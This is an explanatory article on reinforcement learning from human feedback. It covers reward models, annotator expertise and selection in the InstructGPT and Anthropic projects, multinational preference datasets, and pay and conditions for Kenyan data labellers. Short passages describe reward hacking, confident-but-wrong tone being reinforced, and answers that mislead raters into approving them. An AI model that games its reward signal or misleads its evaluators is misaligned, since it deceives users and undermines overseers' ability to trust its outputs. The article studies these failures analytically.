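# The limits of human feedback in training chatbots: annotator expertise, outsourced labelling and thumbs-up signals

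## How people's judgements train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 made the method widely known. The large AI companies still use people's judgements in developing their chatbots.

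RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise what makes an answer good, such as tact, without being able to define it. But a model that learns from people's judgements also learns from the faults in them. Annotators, the people who make these judgements, often lack the knowledge to assess a technical answer. Companies outsource much of the work to low-paid workers. The like and dislike buttons under a chatbot's answers collect judgements for free, but they record very little about what was wrong or what the user wanted. How much damage each of these problems does depends on what the model learns from a person's judgement.

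### Before the feedback

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a language model to predict each next word in a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and when his terms began and ended.

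Developers call this further training post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Fine-tuning moves the model towards one particular text word by word, while RLHF works on whole answers and moves the model away from bad ones as well as towards good ones.

### From a choice to a score

RLHF starts with sampling, in which the developer has the model answer each prompt in a set more than once. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. An annotator then makes a preference comparison by reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one.

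The modern procedure goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which annotators watched two short video clips of a program's behaviour and chose one. They could also call the clips equally good, in which case the researchers gave each clip half the credit, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. Leaving such pairs out is sensible, but it has a drawback when the answers are technical, because the reward model learns nothing from annotators' admissions that a question is beyond them.

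Comparisons alone cannot drive the training, because it takes far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. So the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model too, often a copy of the one in training, with an alteration: it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores with people's choices:

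$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. When the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. The 2017 paper points out that chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

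Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make those 100 choices as probable as possible, and that happens when the formula's output equals the observed share, 0.73. Solving for the gap gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 0.99,$$

or about one point. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90% majority about 2.2 and a 99% majority about 4.6. (In real projects a pair often gets a single judgement, and the reward model has to pool what it can from many similar pairs. The principle is the same.)

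The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 fit the 73 votes as well as scores of 101 and 100, or of −4 and −5, so a single answer's score means nothing by itself. A comparison therefore can't record that both answers are wrong. If they are, and 73 people prefer the better-written one, the reward model learns the same gap as it would if both answers were correct and 73 people preferred the slightly clearer one.

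The formula also leaves out why 27 people chose B. They may have clicked carelessly, preferred short answers, or been the only people in the group who noticed a false claim in A. Careless clicks are label noise. They shrink the gap without reversing it, and more judgements make the estimate more precise. If most annotators missed the false claim because few of them know the subject, that is systematic bias, and another hundred annotators from the same pool will reproduce it. The formula treats the two cases alike. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) object that current techniques model disagreement between people as noise, so that the majority wins. Such disagreement is common. In three early projects they cite, the agreement rate (the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and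 a researcher, made the same choice) ranged from 63% to 77%. For comparison, with a split of 73 to 27, two annotators picked at random agree about 61% of the time.

### Training towards the score

Once the reward model is fitted, the developer uses it to train the chatbot. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many prompts.

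The score is not the only thing the developer maximises. In a common version, each answer counts for

$$r(\text{answer}) - \beta \,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability of that answer under the chatbot in training, $p_{\text{start}}$ is its probability under the chatbot as it stood before RLHF, and $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. An answer that has become 7.4 times as probable as it was costs $2\beta$, since the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1 that comes to 0.2 points, a modest price beside the one-point gap that 73 votes out of 100 produced.

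The penalty is used because the reward model stands in for human judges but is reliable only for answers like those the annotators judged. It can give undeserved high scores to answers that are very different. Training that exploits such errors is called reward hacking, and Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often write nonsense. Developers also collect new judgements from time to time, because the chatbot's answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

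None of this helps when the annotators themselves favoured the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues describe how this can happen with tone. In the pretrained model, a confident manner and a correct answer may tend to go together, so the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the training then reinforces confidence whether or not the answer is right. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because confident answers were already common before this training began. The lack of a zero on the scale of scores does no harm at this stage, because the training only needs to establish which answers to a prompt outscore which others. It favours the highest-scoring answers even when all of them are bad.

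### Annotators and users

In a privacy leaflet, OpenAI says that RLHF uses feedback from AI trainers, red teamers (testers who try to make the model misbehave), employees, and users whose settings allow it. For most purposes, these can be divided into people who judge answers as a job and people who are just using the product.

Paid annotators follow written instructions, usually on prompts that someone else wrote. The company can select them, train them and check their work. Its own choices also shape the data, because whoever writes the instructions has to decide what counts as a good answer. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called this a second layer of arbitrary choice, on top of the choice of annotators, and knew of no public research on its effects.

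Users judge a chatbot's answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They know what they wanted, whereas an annotator has to guess it from the prompt. But many of them asked because they did not know the answer, nobody has told them what a thumbs-up should mean, and those who click are not a random sample of users. Casper and colleagues still expected cost to push companies towards this free feedback, and warned that the data can be biased or even deliberately sabotaged.

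A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also let the developer train on the whole conversation. OpenAI may do this even if the user has opted out of training, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has a similar rule for its consumer products. It stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. The developer can therefore often see what the user asked and what the chatbot replied, but still has to infer what the user objected to.

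### Forms of judgement

A chatbot might give a friendly, well-organised answer that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 instead of 1989. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads it beside a curt answer with the right year and, ideally, picks the curt one. The developer learns which answer the annotator preferred, but not how strongly, or that the date was the reason. On a graded scale, the annotator might give the friendly answer 3 out of 7. Binary feedback would be a thumbs-down on that answer alone, with no reason given. A correction would change 1991 to 1989, and a written comment could explain that the year is wrong but the rest is fine.

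Each more detailed kind of feedback is harder to give or to use. Casper and colleagues found that grading answers is harder for people than comparing them, and less consistent, because annotators use the scale differently and their marks shift with the order in which the answers appear. If the scale has only a few fixed steps, the ranking that the reward model learns can even be the reverse of the true one. Corrections take effort and are only as good as the corrector, so an annotator who believes the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 won't correct an answer that gives that date. Comments carry the most information per judgement, but the reward model has to be trained on numbers, and converting comments into numbers is hard. Sorting answers into preset labels, of which like and dislike are the smallest set, takes less effort but goes wrong when the label a person wants is missing.

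Comparisons became the usual choice as a compromise, but they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues show the effect with a numerical example. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Answers of type B are worth 10 when the evaluator recognises their value, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. B is therefore worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted scores put A ahead by about 0.4 points. Comparisons reward whatever most people prefer most of the time, which is the wrong measure for a technical answer whose merit only a minority of annotators can see.

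### What better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues, 32 researchers in all, published their survey when RLHF was the main way to prepare a language model for release, and it is now best read as a map of the problems as they stood in 2023. They sorted the problems into two classes. A *tractable* problem is one that developers could address within RLHF by doing it better. A *fundamental* problem is one that they could fully overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF, so that they must either avoid it or make up for it by other means. Thirteen problems fall in the tractable class and ten in the fundamental class. Some concern the reward model or the reinforcement learning. These are the ones that concern the human feedback:

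| Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|
| Selecting representative people and getting good judgements from them | People cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well |
| Annotators with harmful biases or opinions | Answers can mislead people into approving them |
| Annotators who deliberately corrupt the data | Limited budgets force a choice between cost and quality |
| Simple mistakes from haste or inattention | Rich forms of feedback are slow, and quick forms are poor |
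| Annotators who see only part of what matters | |
| Unrepresentative choice of examples to judge | |

Under this scheme, the problems with outsourced labelling are mostly tractable. For instance, Casper and colleagues mention that payment per item gives annotators a reason to cut corners, and a company can change how it pays. Annotators' lack of knowledge and the limited information in a thumbs-up click count as fundamental problems.

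Casper and colleagues describe the division between tractable and fundamental problems as soft in a footnote. They count simple mistakes as tractable, for example, although no one will ever eliminate them. Their entry on difficult tasks is open to a different criticism, because difficulty depends on who is judging. A question about drug interactions may defeat a crowdworker (someone hired through an online platform for small tasks, who needs no subject knowledge) but be routine for a pharmacist, and training on the pharmacist's judgements is still RLHF. So for many of today's technical questions, the limit comes from the choice of annotators, which is expensive but possible to change. The limit is fundamental in the survey's strict sense only where no available person could judge the answer. Casper and colleagues did have such cases in mind, since they expected the problem to be worst with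 models of superhuman ability.

The trade-off between detailed feedback and feedback that takes little effort seems more likely to last. Better software can make a comment quicker to write or easier to convert into a score, but somebody still has to read the answer closely enough to have something to say about it.

### Where human judgement stands in 2026

RLHF is now, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training", alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer. The program might compare a sum with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. This approach is usually called *verifiable reward*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can. A checking program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas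 a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. For open-ended helpfulness, which programs mostly cannot check, the guide still recommends reward models trained on human preferences.

AI judges, language models that compare or mark answers in place of people, now handle some of these open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics (written criteria that an AI judge uses to mark an answer) as types of reward in current training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the switch to an AI judge as replacing the probability that a human prefers A, in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, but many of its problems can remain too, because a biased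 or overconfident judge distorts the training target much as a biased annotator would.

The companies still collect human judgements. In its September 2026 system card (the technical report accompanying a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026) lists human-preference data among its post-training material in the summary of training data that European law requires for its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and data that the company made with experienced professionals among the sources. None of the three companies discloses what share of its training relies on human judgement, so outsiders can't tell how far that share has shrunk.

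OpenAI has disclosed more about how it combines different kinds of feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates each sampled answer by several reward signals at once. These cover whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Human judgement is therefore one input among several, and the weight the company gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

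Human judgement can also reach a chatbot indirectly, through an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for post-training, included an RLHF stage but collected no new judgements for it. It took prompts from a public set of human comparisons, left that set's preference labels out of the training, and used an existing open reward model to score every answer. The new chatbot therefore inherits the limits of people its developers never met, those whose judgements went into the reward model's training data.

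## InstructGPT: about forty contractors and the instructions they followed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) is the most detailed public account of such a workforce. Published some months before ChatGPT was released, it describes how OpenAI used the judgements of about forty contractors to turn GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

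The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so one ranking of nine answers could give the reward model 36 comparisons. About four-fifths of the ranked prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and the contractors wrote the rest. More than 96% of the data was in English.

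### Choosing the contractors

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Because some customers' prompts were violent, sexual or political, it wanted people who would notice when a text might upset or harm someone, and it set a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive passages in texts that the researchers had already labelled.
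- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. (OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.)

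The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own judgements on the flagging and the ranking, and a mark of 6 for the writing. These cut-offs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

Information about the people who passed comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had 5% each. Casper and colleagues round the combined Filipino and Bangladeshi share up to "roughly 50%", and the team is often remembered that way. The percentages fit four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans among 18 people who gave a nationality. The nationalities of the other 22 or so contractors are unknown, so the true share of Filipinos and Bangladeshis could be anywhere from 20% to 75%. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and about as many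 thought the pay was fair.

### What the instructions asked for

Annotators had written instructions to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer did what the user meant, in clear language and without rambling, and did not assume, for example, that "football" was the American game. A truthful answer invented nothing and corrected false premises. A harmless answer avoided damage to people, property, institutions and the environment.

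These aims often conflict, and OpenAI changed their order of priority during the project. It had annotators put helpfulness first when producing the training data, to postpone some hard design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness came first on most tasks because, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, "this is what we really care about". The training priority affected InstructGPT, which usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

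As an exception, the evaluation instructions let annotators favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided it was not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This left a lot to each annotator's judgement, and annotators could not see where the customer meant to use the answer.

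OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and even this minor instruction may have made InstructGPT hedge more. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

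### How well it worked

The annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers first showed GPT-3 examples of how to follow instructions.

Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, annotators found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. RLHF for the largest model also took little computation, less than 2% of what was used to pretrain GPT-3.

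On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods, the InstructGPT models generally beat GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred it to a model a hundred times larger. It had mainly learned to do what the prompt asked, which GPT-3 often failed to do.

### Agreement and the selection effect

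The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If opinion were split to the same degree on every pair of answers, that rate would mean about 84% of annotators preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other. Ouyang and colleagues call the agreement rate quite high for such a complex task. It is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

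To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several judgements per comparison would have helped to show where the contractors disagreed. They add that even then, following the average judgement may be wrong, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

High agreement is also weak evidence that the annotators represent users, because OpenAI had chosen them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Casper and colleagues call this a clear selection effect. Suppose half of users prefer brief answers, the other half and the researchers prefer thorough ones, and length decides the choice in a third of the test items. A candidate who prefers brief answers then agrees with the researchers at most 67% of the time and misses the 75% cut-off, while one who prefers thorough answers can pass. The remaining annotators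 will agree with each other about length, and the reward model will learn to favour thorough answers for all users.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's screening of annotators had little effect. OpenAI hired a second group from the same two companies without giving them the screening test, and kept their judgements out of the training data. These held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened ones, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. OpenAI also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

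So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the held-out annotators came from the same labour pool as the others, and people with ordinary tastes would also prefer InstructGPT to a model that often ignored the request. None of these checks involved OpenAI's customers, whose prompts the annotators were interpreting.

The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the list towards their contacts. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the annotators, the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about them, and the customers, but they do not claim that any of these are the right people to ask.

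### Anthropic's crowdworkers

A month later Anthropic described a team it had assembled on different principles. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They therefore spot-checked the workers' writing and did not select anyone for agreement.

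| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon's Mechanical Turk (US workers) and Upwork |
| Source of the prompts | Mostly customers | The annotators themselves |
| Meaning of "better" | Detailed written criteria | Largely the annotator's own intuition |
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 regular workers |
| White | 32% | 68% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% |
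| Agreement with researchers | About 75% sought at hiring | About 63%, measured afterwards |

An advantage of Anthropic's method was that annotators judged answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what somebody else had wanted. But the method also made the dataset depend on very few people. Roughly 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed them. Of the 115 people in Anthropic's wider pool, 82% were white and only one was Hispanic.

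Bai and colleagues call 63% poor agreement, but part of the gap was probably label noise. Their largest reward model, trained only on the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if individual workers' errors partly cancelled out. Other errors did not cancel out, such as the workers' frequent preference for answers with broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

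Anthropic's experience also shows why agreement is a doubtful measure of an annotator's quality. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between the answers was harder. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving its candidates a prepared test, but a company that monitors agreement during ordinary work may penalise the people who take on the hardest questions.

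### Asking people in several countries

Later projects recruited much more widely. The largest open one is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question, which they could not do with most of InstructGPT's data.

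Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the two. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a few recruits from Brazil or India would not represent what people there want.

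The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores favoured secular reasoning and self-expression over tradition and security, compared with only 41% of people's own scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards tradition.

This matters for RLHF because annotators can only choose among the answers in front of them. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and every answer on offer is secular, an annotator who would have liked a religious one cannot show that preference. Even a perfectly representative group of annotators would not solve this problem. With the usual sampling method, on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model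 to write four answers representing diverse values in one go, the share rose to 60%. Fine-tuning on these sets also taught models to follow a chosen set of values, which fine-tuning on ordinary sets barely did. In that experiment, an AI judge rather than a person picked the preferred answers and assessed the outcome.

Wide recruitment also does not help if the developer later removes the disagreements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another open dataset, drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each item. It then kept only the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the item if even those were far apart, on the reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it also removes the judgement of a person who alone noticed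 a mistake, and the questions on which people from different places really do differ.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. This gives outsiders some influence over what counts as a good answer, which InstructGPT's researchers had decided themselves, though OpenAI still chooses which objections to act on.

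### What companies disclose now

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these practices the companies use for their current chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Three of the questions cover where a company's new human-made data comes from, what instructions it gives the people who produce it, and where those people live and how they are paid and protected. The average total score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The score fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of some old ones. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. OpenAI, which in 2022 had published its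 annotators' nationalities and long extracts from their instructions, lost 14 points.

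## Low-paid labelling in Kenya

In the months before it published the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI was also buying labels from Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo (2023) investigated this work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The article made ChatGPT a well-known example of low-paid AI labour, but the workers it described were labelling text for a safety filter, not ranking the chatbot's answers.

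### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it text that November. Around three dozen workers read and labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. One worker had recurring visions after reading an account of bestiality committed in front of a child, and all four workers interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them.

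Sama disputed much of what Perrigo learned about the conditions:

| | Workers and internal documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

A worker who read 250 passages in nine hours would have about two minutes for each, compared with almost eight minutes if there were 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range.

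OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama gave the junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, about $70 extra because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Senior labellers, who checked the others' work, could take home up to $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

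OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counselling and refuse tasks without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

Sama ended its labelling work for OpenAI early. In February 2022 it began a separate pilot project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that Sama then cancelled all its work for the company. But four employees said their managers had given them a different reason: an earlier TIME article about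 Sama's content moderators for Facebook.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI never paid the full contract price. Most of the workers moved to jobs without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Managers told them that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One worker recalled answering that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### A filter for toxic text

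OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. A classifier learns to recognise hate speech or sexual violence from many passages marked as such. OpenAI confirmed that it built the resulting tool into ChatGPT, where such a filter can block a toxic answer before the user sees it. The labels also helped the company remove toxic text from its training data.

Sama's workers put single passages into categories, whereas InstructGPT's annotators chose which answers they preferred. A Sama worker's mistake might make the filter block harmless text or miss something harmful, but it would not train a reward model to prefer a worse answer. The Sama case is therefore good evidence about how AI companies buy labour, but weak evidence about the quality of the judgements used in RLHF.

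Labelling text for a filter can still require difficult judgements. In March 2022 a Sama worker had to classify a story in which a rape victim later appears to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but Perrigo found no reply in the document where she had asked.

### Workers who wrote or ranked answers

There is less documentation of the Kenyans and Filipinos who worked on the chatbot answers themselves. Some of the documentation on Filipinos comes from OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors, a few of whom were Filipino. Most respondents thought their pay was fair, but they were answering a survey by the company that paid for their work.

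In Kenya, one route into such work was Remotasks, a website run by Scale AI. Its tasks included copywriting, labelling media and "AI model training", according to Musau's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024). The last term is broad and could include ranking or writing answers. Kenyans also did chatbot work through other companies. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan who has spent eight years in data labelling, doing work that ranges from tagging photographs to prompting the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

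A platform's records of its workers' locations can be wrong. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a messaging group where people traded accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform for AI training. Someone with a Kenyan phone number was offering verified accounts registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. An annotator listed as Filipino may therefore be a Kenyan using a bought account, who would struggle to complain to the platform if it withheld payment.

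### Who bears the risk

Usually, an AI company decides what it needs, a vendor such as Sama or Scale AI finds and manages the workers, and the workers produce the labels or answers. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss nonprofit, mapped some of these connections. According to a summary by BHRRC, which monitors companies' effects on human rights, data flowed from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from them to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

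Vendors often keep the client's name secret, and 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that Kenyan data labellers are campaigning against strict non-disclosure agreements. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an unreleased product. But workers who do not know the client cannot complain to it about unpaid work or name it in a lawsuit, and those barred from discussing a project will struggle to prove their experience to another employer. The client avoids bad publicity and can leave working conditions to the vendor, as OpenAI did in its reply to Perrigo.

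Payment by the task shifts further risk to the worker. Remotasks promised payment "per accepted task", as quoted in NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*. Suppose a task pays $1 and takes 20 minutes, which looks like $3 an hour. If the worker also spends 10 minutes finding the task and reading its instructions, and the platform rejects one task in five, the real rate is $1.60. An hourly employer would have to pay for the searching and the rejected work. (Whether such incentives also make the labels worse is a separate question.)

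Several Remotasks workers told CBS News that they were sometimes not paid. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said the company would close an account the day before payday and allege a policy violation. Remotasks replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. It shut down in Kenya in March 2024 and, Gold reports, also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan. According to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers describe their own jobs, some Kenyans also lost savings when the payment service AirTM froze their balances over claims that they had obtained the money improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks.

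Sama's staff have more protection, since they receive a monthly salary and most of their contracts last as long as the client's project. But this also ties their jobs to the client. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, found that Sama gave no one a permanent contract, even after several years. Between contracts, workers could be "benched", or left to wait unpaid for a possible renewal.

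In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama, which then gave notice to 1,108 employees. Most of them worked on AI training, according to HapaKenya (2026). Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

### The dispute over fair pay

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and its minimum rates for particular jobs do not cover data labelling, so researchers compare labellers' pay with pay for similar jobs or with the cost of living.

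| Workers | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Junior Sama labellers on the OpenAI project, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | Minimum for a Nairobi receptionist: $1.52 an hour |
| Sama's lowest-paid Kenyan staff, from August 2025 | 30,805 shillings ($238) a month | Above the legal minimum, below independent estimates of a living wage |
| 57 Kenyan data workers surveyed in 2026 | On average 21,850 shillings a month for women and 26,107 for men, from their main employer or platform | 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs; no women and two in ten men earned enough to cover work and living costs |

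The argument for these jobs is that they pay more than the legal minimum in a country that badly needs work. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays its staff more than the minimum and on time, and those on fixed-term contracts have private health insurance. The OpenAI labellers' reaction to the cancellation also suggests that they preferred the work to the alternatives, despite the harm it did them. K24 TV reported that one Remotasks user showed Kenya's president, William Ruto, earnings of $284 as proof that online jobs pay well, but it didn't say how many hours the work had taken.

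Critics reply that a legal wage may not be enough to live on. Sama says it pays a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. Workers told Fairwork that they lived hand to mouth, and some relied on loans. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who represents former Facebook moderators in Kenya, told Radio Generation's *Mutemi* that the AI industry exploits Africa at every stage, from raw materials and data to labour.

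Some critics also point to the gap between the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama and the wages that workers took home. The gap overstates Sama's profit, because the company had other costs, which it has not itemised. But it suggests that OpenAI could have afforded higher wages. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. If junior labellers had worked all of those hours at $1.44 an hour, they would have taken home about $23,000 in total. Doubling that would have added around 12% to the bill, before tax.

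The comparison with a receptionist makes the labellers' pay look worse than it was, because it sets take-home pay against a legal minimum that normally applies before tax. The critics have a stronger case on working conditions. An extra $70 a month is little compensation for lasting psychological harm, and workers who need their contracts renewed may be afraid to complain. One worker told Fairwork that Sama's response was "You have a choice; you can quit" when workers asked for higher pay or shorter hours.

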